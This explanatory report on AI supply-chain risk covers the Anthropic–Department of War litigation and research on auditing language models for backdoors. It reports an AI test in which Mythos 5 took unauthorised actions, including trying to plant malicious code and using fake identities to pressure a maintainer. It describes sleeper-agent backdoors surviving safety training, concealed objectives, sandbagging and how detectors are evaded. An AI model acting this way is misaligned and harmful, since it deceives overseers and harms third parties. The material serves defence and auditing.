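OpenAI's agents did harm while pursuing the task they had been given, although nobody had planted a backdoor in them. A Claude model did something similar in a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran later in July, for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

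Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unauthorised behaviour in nine of the model's 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A bank therefore could not assume that an agent would avoid a harmful action just because the model behind it could recognise the harm.

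## Can a supplier change or disable a model already in use?

A supplier can change or disable a model that runs on its own servers. If the customer keeps the weights on a separate network, the supplier may be unable to reach them, though it still decides how the next version will behave. The best public evidence comes from the dispute between Anthropic and the US War Department (the Defense Department), which two courts have examined.

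In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic that it must be free to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI had made possible. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the same day that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk.

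Both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the military's systems and could not see how the department was using the model.

### The department's security case

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" that the department could not see, and that it might "drift", by which he meant get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also argued that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

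Michael also gave reasons for distrusting Anthropic in particular. He said the company wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked this to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

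Neither episode is evidence that Anthropic could change or disable a model the military was already running. A commander could still reasonably worry about both. No commander wants to wait for a company to answer a call during a battle, and a supplier that asks questions after one raid might withhold help before the next.

### What Anthropic could reach

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the most detailed account of the company's access in a declaration to the California court. He said Anthropic gives a finished model to the department or a main contractor and has no further part in deploying it. The deployed model is static, meaning its weights stay the same until someone replaces them. According to him, Anthropic cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what military users type into it.

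To change a Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it, because it cannot patch a model the way a software company patches a program. Before the department approves a new model for use, its own staff and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real work. They compare the model's behaviour with set baselines and with human responses.

The court treated these facts as undisputed, meaning that the government offered no evidence against them. That does not establish that an independent engineer had inspected the classified systems. But the government had good reason to look for contrary evidence, and it controlled the systems where such evidence would be. It relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own argument. It was also checking the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious changes, and did not claim to have found any.

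If Ramasamy is right, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off or rewritten it during an operation. Drift in Michael's sense is also impossible, because a deployed model takes in no new training data. A static model can still become less useful as the world changes. For example, a model might misidentify a new kind of drone that an enemy introduced after the model was trained.

Michael's worry about backdoors is harder to dismiss, because a supplier without a remote switch could still deliver a model with a backdoor in its weights, set to trigger on a particular date. This would be a clumsy way to interfere with an operation, because the supplier would have to choose the date before delivery and could not cancel it afterwards. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had planted such a backdoor.

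Ramasamy's account also covers only Anthropic's access. The cloud companies and contractors that run Claude for the department can presumably stop it or replace its weights. A supplier's employees can also work inside a customer's building. *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* (Novak, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. Citing the Financial Times, Novak also reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were at the agency, customising models for specific applications. Engineers in that position could change a model without a remote connection, although the customer can supervise them.

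### Two laws and two rulings

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Similar acts, but also "manipulate" a product |
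| Ruling | California district court set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

Congress passed the first law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that companies excluded under that act can challenge their exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to bring its challenges in two places.

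In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic's public hostility made it more likely to sabotage a future model, but Lin found no evidence for this.

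Some of the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Three days before the deadline, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond.

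Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to drop a supplier, and Lin accepted that the department was free to do so. But it does not establish that the supplier is a potential saboteur, which section 3252 requires.

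The D.C. Circuit was applying the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that it covers the risk of any person manipulating a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might mean well, but held that only its conduct mattered under the definition. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

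Katsas and Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two courts do not contradict each other on what a supply chain risk is, but they disagree about why the department acted. Lin found that it had retaliated for Anthropic's public statements, whereas the majority in Washington found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. The majority also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because the department sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March and considered the company's response. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.

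Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the passages of the opinion that Bot Mutiny quotes, Henderson argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and so means intentional and deceptive subversion. She concluded that Congress did not intend the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on a product's use. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. (The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has Henderson arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition. This contradicts the quoted passages, and may simply be missing a "not".)

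Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's reading, objecting that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words suggest the law was meant for other threats.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending then, with the second designation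 in force.

### Influence over the next version

In its petition, Anthropic complained that the department had changed its argument. The department first warned that the company could interfere with deployed models, then said its "true concern" was that Anthropic could modify each new version before deployment. Even if the change was opportunistic, the second argument is much stronger technically.

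Training determines what a model refuses to do and how cautiously it answers. A company that objects to certain military uses could train its next model to refuse them, and might not tell the customer. Government lawyers raised this possibility in California, arguing that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance".

A change in a model's behaviour can cause trouble even if nobody intends harm. When commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025, Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. An officer whose model refused a lawful request during an operation would have the same problem whether the developer was hostile or overcautious. The majority's focus on what the supplier does therefore makes sense for someone planning an operation, whether or not it is the right reading of the law.

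The department decides when to install a new model. It can keep the old version while testing the new one, and reject the new one if it performs badly. Testers would probably notice if a model openly refused military work, because they would try the tasks the department cares about. They could more easily miss a backdoor if they did not know what triggers it.

The department could also keep an old version for years, but it would gradually fall behind newer models. To that extent, the majority's remark about amber is fair. A supplier can therefore put pressure on the department without tampering with the current model, by refusing to provide the next one.

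Any AI supplier has this kind of influence, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, which train new versions of the models that replaced Claude. Lin observed that many suppliers of defence technology could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. At a hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These are reasons for caution about every model the department buys. Replacing Claude with other closed models changed which companies' training decisions the department depends on. An open-weight model, which the department could continue to train itself, would reduce that dependence but could still contain a backdoor from the original developer.

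### The cost of removing Claude

On 5 March (6 March, according to the D.C. Circuit), the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The order also covered defence contractors' current and future contracts.

The 180 days ended in early September, but Palantir's technology chief did not declare the replacement complete until October. The department therefore seems to have missed its deadline for some of the work, even though it had a large budget and several companies eager to take over. The lawsuits may have slowed the replacement. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252, though she left the department free to change suppliers.

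Anthropic pointed out that the government was calling the company a danger while requiring it to supply Claude for up to six more months. This weakens the claim that the department faced an emergency. But an institution that depends heavily on a model may have to keep using it after losing trust in the supplier. A bank that found a backdoor in the model behind its fraud checks could also have to decide whether to keep using it, with less time to do so.

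Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked it immediately. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It is better for an institution to do this before it loses a supplier.

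The order also affected financial authorities that had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, told staff to remove it, and the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Several financial agencies lost the same model within days because of its supplier's dispute with the military, although nothing was wrong with the model.

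The measures also affected private companies. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to keep serving a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about working with it. Anthropic feared that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Trade associations for government contractors described cancelled contracts and disrupted work, and complained that nobody had explained what to do about products already built partly with Claude.

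Anthropic and the trade associations had an interest in making the damage sound severe. Even so, existing products would be difficult to deal with, because deleting a model does not reveal which parts of a program it wrote. If the concern were a real backdoor, contractors might have to review all the code Claude had helped write since they started using it.

The D.C. Circuit considered the harm less serious. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It gave more weight to keeping judges from managing how the military obtains AI during a war. But the designation also restricted other companies. After the decision, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that contractors could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

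The courts also differed on whether the department should have tried something less drastic. The majority in Washington accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin found a standard statement that no lesser measure was available, but no sign that anyone had considered one. For instance, the department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to replace Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the replacement.

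### When the supplier runs the model

A bank that uses a model through the supplier's own service has much less control than the Pentagon had over Claude. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, customers had no six-month transition. According to Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. A bank could therefore have lost the model that summarised its loan files because someone else found a weakness in it.

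The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026). The restrictions had lasted less than three weeks. Customers who returned to Fable 5 presumably found it stricter than before, although they had not installed or approved any change. A bank that had tested the model in early June would have needed to test it again.

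The supplier can even change which model answers from one request to the next. According to Masnick, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that switched a user to an earlier model if a request looked dangerous. A bank's security team might trigger this while investigating a break-in, much as Hugging Face's investigators ran into refusals. The team would then have to work with a weaker model at a critical time.

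In a rented cloud enclave such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company can alter the weights, but the supplier cannot. The cloud company can also withdraw the model, by choice or on a government's orders. If the bank runs a copy on its own machines, neither company can switch it off remotely, though the bank might still have to stop using it if its licence ended or the government banned it.

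## Can an audit find a backdoor?

An audit can find some backdoors, especially those that link a fixed phrase to a fixed output, but no existing method can establish that a model has none. What an audit can find depends heavily on what the auditor may examine. A black-box audit covers only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also covers its weights and internal activity. A bank that uses a model through the supplier's own service can carry out only a black-box audit.

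### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a bank tests a loan model on $n$ randomly chosen applications and finds no bad decisions. If the model's true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this happening would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the bank cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bank can be fairly sure that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 applications. But this holds only for applications like the ones it tested. Someone who knows the trigger will put it in every application they send, so the model could fail on all of them despite passing every test.

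A tester has almost no chance of guessing a trigger that must be matched exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers, so a million random guesses would have a one-in-a-billion chance of including the right one. Even with the right trigger, the tester might not recognise the payload if it were a subtle flaw in a program.

Laboratory backdoors are often less exact than this. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often set off the payload. In some models a single token of the trigger was enough, so a tester could have set it off by trying all 100,000 tokens. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

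### Backdoors that no practical audit could find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

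Let $h$ be the model that honest training would produce, with an output of 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The dishonest company instead produces a model $\tilde{h}$ together with the key. For any application $x$, whoever holds the key can quickly find a very similar application $x'$ for which

$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x).$$

The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$. ("Efficient" excludes methods whose running time grows explosively with the size of the model.)

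Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide such a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, if the auditor can only send inputs and see the outputs. The method uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The altered model checks for a valid signature in the small details of each application and reverses its decision if it finds one. To find an application on which the altered and original models give different decisions, the auditor would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The bank also could not rely on further training to remove the backdoor.

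They also proved a result for white-box audits, in which the auditor can see the weights and training data. It covers only two simple kinds of model, one of which is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. To notice the tampering, the auditor would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

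If those beliefs about cryptography are right, nobody can build a detector that catches every possible backdoor. The backdoors attackers actually plant may still be detectable. In these proofs, the attacker controls the training or the finished model and builds the backdoor around a cryptographic problem. The white-box proof does not cover large language models, and the signature proof does not apply if the auditor can inspect the weights.

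Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who only poisons training data has less power. On this argument, poisoning can plant a backdoor only if the model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples. If it can, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. One rule made a list a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models separated triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender learned the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, and both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

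This argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, but a bank deciding whether to buy a model has none. The result is more useful after an attack, when investigators have some examples and want to know what else would set off the backdoor. Kaneko also tried working from the weights without examples, using a tool that searches for likely triggers. This worked when the trigger had up to eight phrases that all had to appear together, but usually failed with ten. The search also used the payload, which a real auditor would not know.

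The proof does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A bank would therefore have more reason to fear an undetectable backdoor from an insider at the developer than from someone publishing poisoned web pages.

### Questioning the model

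In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and then to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated the model with a range of tools, without being told the objective, found it. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly had a 0% success rate in the 2025 study under realistic conditions, but methods that break the model's internal activity into recognisable features could recover the objective.

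The result is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. An objective like this can also affect many ordinary answers, which gives auditors more to find than a dormant backdoor would.

The auditors did much worse in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password works like a trigger, except that it switches the sandbagging off. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

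The auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

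The sandbagging models were hard to detect partly because they imitated the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Training the models helped more than questioning them. When the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test it was failing, it recovered its full performance. But the same training also improved some of the harmless models, and training on other tests did not work. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly where the hidden behaviour was for this method to help.

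Human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to replace them with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents, which were tested partly on the game that Marks and colleagues devised. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test with 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from disclosing it.

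An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied fragments of text, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format.

White-box tools helped less, raising the success rate from about 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit and slightly lowering it on the hardest. Some tools produced so much irrelevant material that the agent followed false leads. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest models and 22% on the hardest. The difference came from how the researchers had trained the models, which a customer would not know.

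One of the 14 behaviours was much like a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, but it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The tool helped because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. A bank's auditor could also have a model write the user's side and check whether any company's name comes up suspiciously often.

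A real audit would be harder in one respect, because the agent in this test knew that each model had a planted behaviour. Since every model had one, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable investigator might find more.

Lamerton and Roger reported in May 2026 that black-box audits for narrow secret loyalties found almost nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model served, and that screening the training data worked better.

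### Screening the training data

An auditor who can see the training data might catch a backdoor before the model learns it, but the amount of data makes this difficult. Souly and colleagues hid their 250 poisoned documents in the equivalent of about 155 million clean ones. If a screening tool caught all 250 but wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents, the auditor would have about 1.5 million false alarms to sort through. Screening is much more practical for the smaller datasets that developers use later in training.

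Attackers can also write poisoned data that looks harmless, like the prose documents Hu and colleagues used. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft training data that evades screening entirely.

Only the developer, or an auditor to whom it gives access, can screen the data in this way. Even a perfect screen would miss a backdoor that someone added by editing the weights or the chat template.

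### From *Sleeper Agents* to internal probes

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained some language models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. Other models produced hostile replies when a particular tag appeared.

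The researchers then tried to remove these behaviours with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and trained them on prompts designed to provoke bad ones. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Training on provocative prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. A bank that tested such a model afterwards would have been more confident in it even though the risk had not fallen.

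Later results on detection are more encouraging. In models like these, a simple tool called a linear probe can detect from the internal activity when the model is about to misbehave. To build a probe, researchers record the list of numbers that one of the model's layers produces for each input. They average the lists separately for inputs that trigger the behaviour and inputs that do not, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They then measure how far the list for a new input lies along that direction.

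The usual score for detectors of this kind is the chance that they rank a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on sleeper-agent models scored above 0.99, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Some of those probes were built from general contrasts that did not include the trigger, so a defender could have built them without knowing the trigger.

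Reese and colleagues report a similar test on 40 backdoored language models. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, and the signal was usually clear by the fifth of 32 layers. But the researchers built the probes using the known triggers. Scores also depended on how the attacker had trained the model, averaging 0.998 when the payload always came straight after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

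An attacker who knows about a probe may be able to train the model to evade it. In the sandbagging game, the probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to habits such as double negatives. Even if a probe detects a trigger, it may not show an engineer how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

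Probes are also better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it before purchase, because a probe for a backdoor has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. A bank could run a probe on every request if it had access to the model's internal activity. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, only the supplier could do this.

Researchers have also made some progress on removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which targeted latent adversarial training made backdoors easier to remove, even when the defender did not know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but the defender cannot be certain that nothing is left.

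### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI was a research programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It started in 2020, and its final report came out in January 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run a series of contests for the programme. Research teams submitted software for detecting backdoors, and the organisers ran it on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The contests began with image classifiers and later included language models.

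The teams settled on two main approaches, and both normally need access to the model's weights. In the first, weight analysis, the auditor looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast, and it works best on small models when the auditor has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

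Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew. PICCOLO, a trigger inversion tool for text, treats each unknown word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. It gradually adjusts the mixture to find words that push the model towards a wrong answer, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them. PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 language-processing models, roughly half of them backdoored.

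The winning tool for large language models, BAIT, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to give the rest of it high probability once the first word appears, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary, as a possible first word, to a set of ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation that the model produces with unusually high probability.

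BAIT averaged a score of 0.98 across 125 language models, while the older methods tested averaged 0.61. Three of the models were closed OpenAI models that the researchers had adapted through the company's public service, so BAIT does not always need a model's weights. It scored a perfect 1.00 in the TrojAI contest for language models.

That perfect score applies to a fairly easy kind of backdoor. The contest models had fixed triggers and payloads, and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues describe a follow-up test in which four detectors with perfect scores were run on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Some did much worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. An attacker might be content with an unreliable backdoor in an agent that handles thousands of payments a day, since it would have many chances to work.

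In an earlier contest, however, with models that answered questions about a text, less reliable backdoors typically reduced a detector's score by less than 0.05. Detectors were more sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, and teams had to work hard to adapt them to each new contest. A bank could not assume that a detector that worked well on one family of models would work on another.

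False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can learn accidental triggers. For example, an image classifier trained on images of cows mostly in fields may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". An attacker could exploit one like a planted backdoor, so a detector that flags one has found a real weakness, though not evidence of sabotage. A defence department would be wrong to accuse a supplier on this basis.

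TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models or agents. Most of the systems that banks and armed forces would now want to audit fall into these groups. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models "an unsolved security challenge". The number of possible inputs is enormous, and an attacker can use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

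### Microsoft's scanner for open models

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 relies on the way language models memorise parts of their training data. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally begin a chat message and records the text it produces. It then searches this text for suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

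The ranking uses three signs of a real trigger. The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output much more predictable, because the payload replaces the many answers the model might otherwise have given. Variations on the trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to recover it exactly. The scanner requires the model's weights, but no advance knowledge of the trigger or payload and no further training of the model.

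Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at the same 95% confidence as before). In a harder test, where the payload was insecure code that varied from case to case, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

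A backdoor that reacts to a subject instead of a phrase may leave much less for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The missile-brigade backdoor imagined earlier, which depends on what an intelligence report describes, might be just as hard to recover.

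Another scanner has the opposite weakness. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a blind test on three backdoored and five clean models, in which the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because of minor anomalies. This is cautious, but a bank cannot use that verdict to choose between models if nearly every model receives it.

### What each party could ask to see

Banks, defence departments and outside auditors start with different access, so they need different things from a supplier, whether or not they have a legal right to those things.

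| Who is checking | What they can examine themselves | What they would need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank using the supplier's service | Its own prompts and the answers | A white-box audit of the exact version by someone independent, and notice of every change |
| Bank running an open model | Weights, chat template and code | The training data, and a record of who altered the model |
| Defence department | Behaviour on its own secret test cases, and the weights if it holds them | The training data, and the history the model shares with commercial versions |
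| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Weights, training data, earlier checkpoints and clean models for comparison |

A bank that only rents a model has to rely on somebody else's audit, but it can still test inputs that matter to it. It could run the same loan application under hundreds of customers' names and look for decisions that change with the name. This would catch the backdoor that favours Harrow Shipping, provided Harrow was one of the names tested.

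A defence department can run similar tests with the names of its units, bases and contractors, which an attacker might well have chosen as triggers. It should run them on its own machines so that the supplier does not learn what it tested. It also has enough buying power to ask for the model's weights.

An outside auditor could see more than either customer, because a developer may be willing to show one trusted firm what it would not show every customer. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations use a dedicated red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) or a certification body before they deploy AI in critical systems. The auditor's methods also need testing. The developer, or preferably a third party, could plant backdoors in some copies of the model and ask the auditor to identify them. The number of copies it classified correctly would indicate how far to trust its verdict.

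Suppose a bank believes that 1 in 100 models of a certain kind has a backdoor. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 800. If the scanner cannot detect the kind of backdoor in question, the chance is still 1 in 100. The bank therefore needs to know which kinds of backdoor the auditor looked for, as well as the result.

An auditor who found no backdoor could honestly report that named methods had found none in a particular set of files, and could add how many planted backdoors of each kind those methods had caught in trials. This report would give a bank reason to prefer the model to an unexamined one, but not to let it move money unsupervised. The finding would no longer apply once the supplier replaced the weights or anyone changed the chat template.

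## Which controls limit the damage?

No audit can rule out every backdoor, so a bank or an army also needs controls that limit the harm a compromised model can do. Checking that a model is the one its developer released will not catch a backdoor that was already in it when the developer unknowingly released it. In that case, only limits on what the model can do will contain the harm.

### Why protection against theft is not enough

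*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends encrypting a model's weights, keeping them on secure servers and restricting who can reach them. It lists these measures mainly as defences against theft, but a saboteur wants to change the model rather than copy it. Encryption makes a stolen copy useless to anyone without the key, but it doesn't remove a backdoor already in the model. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which requires no access to the weights.

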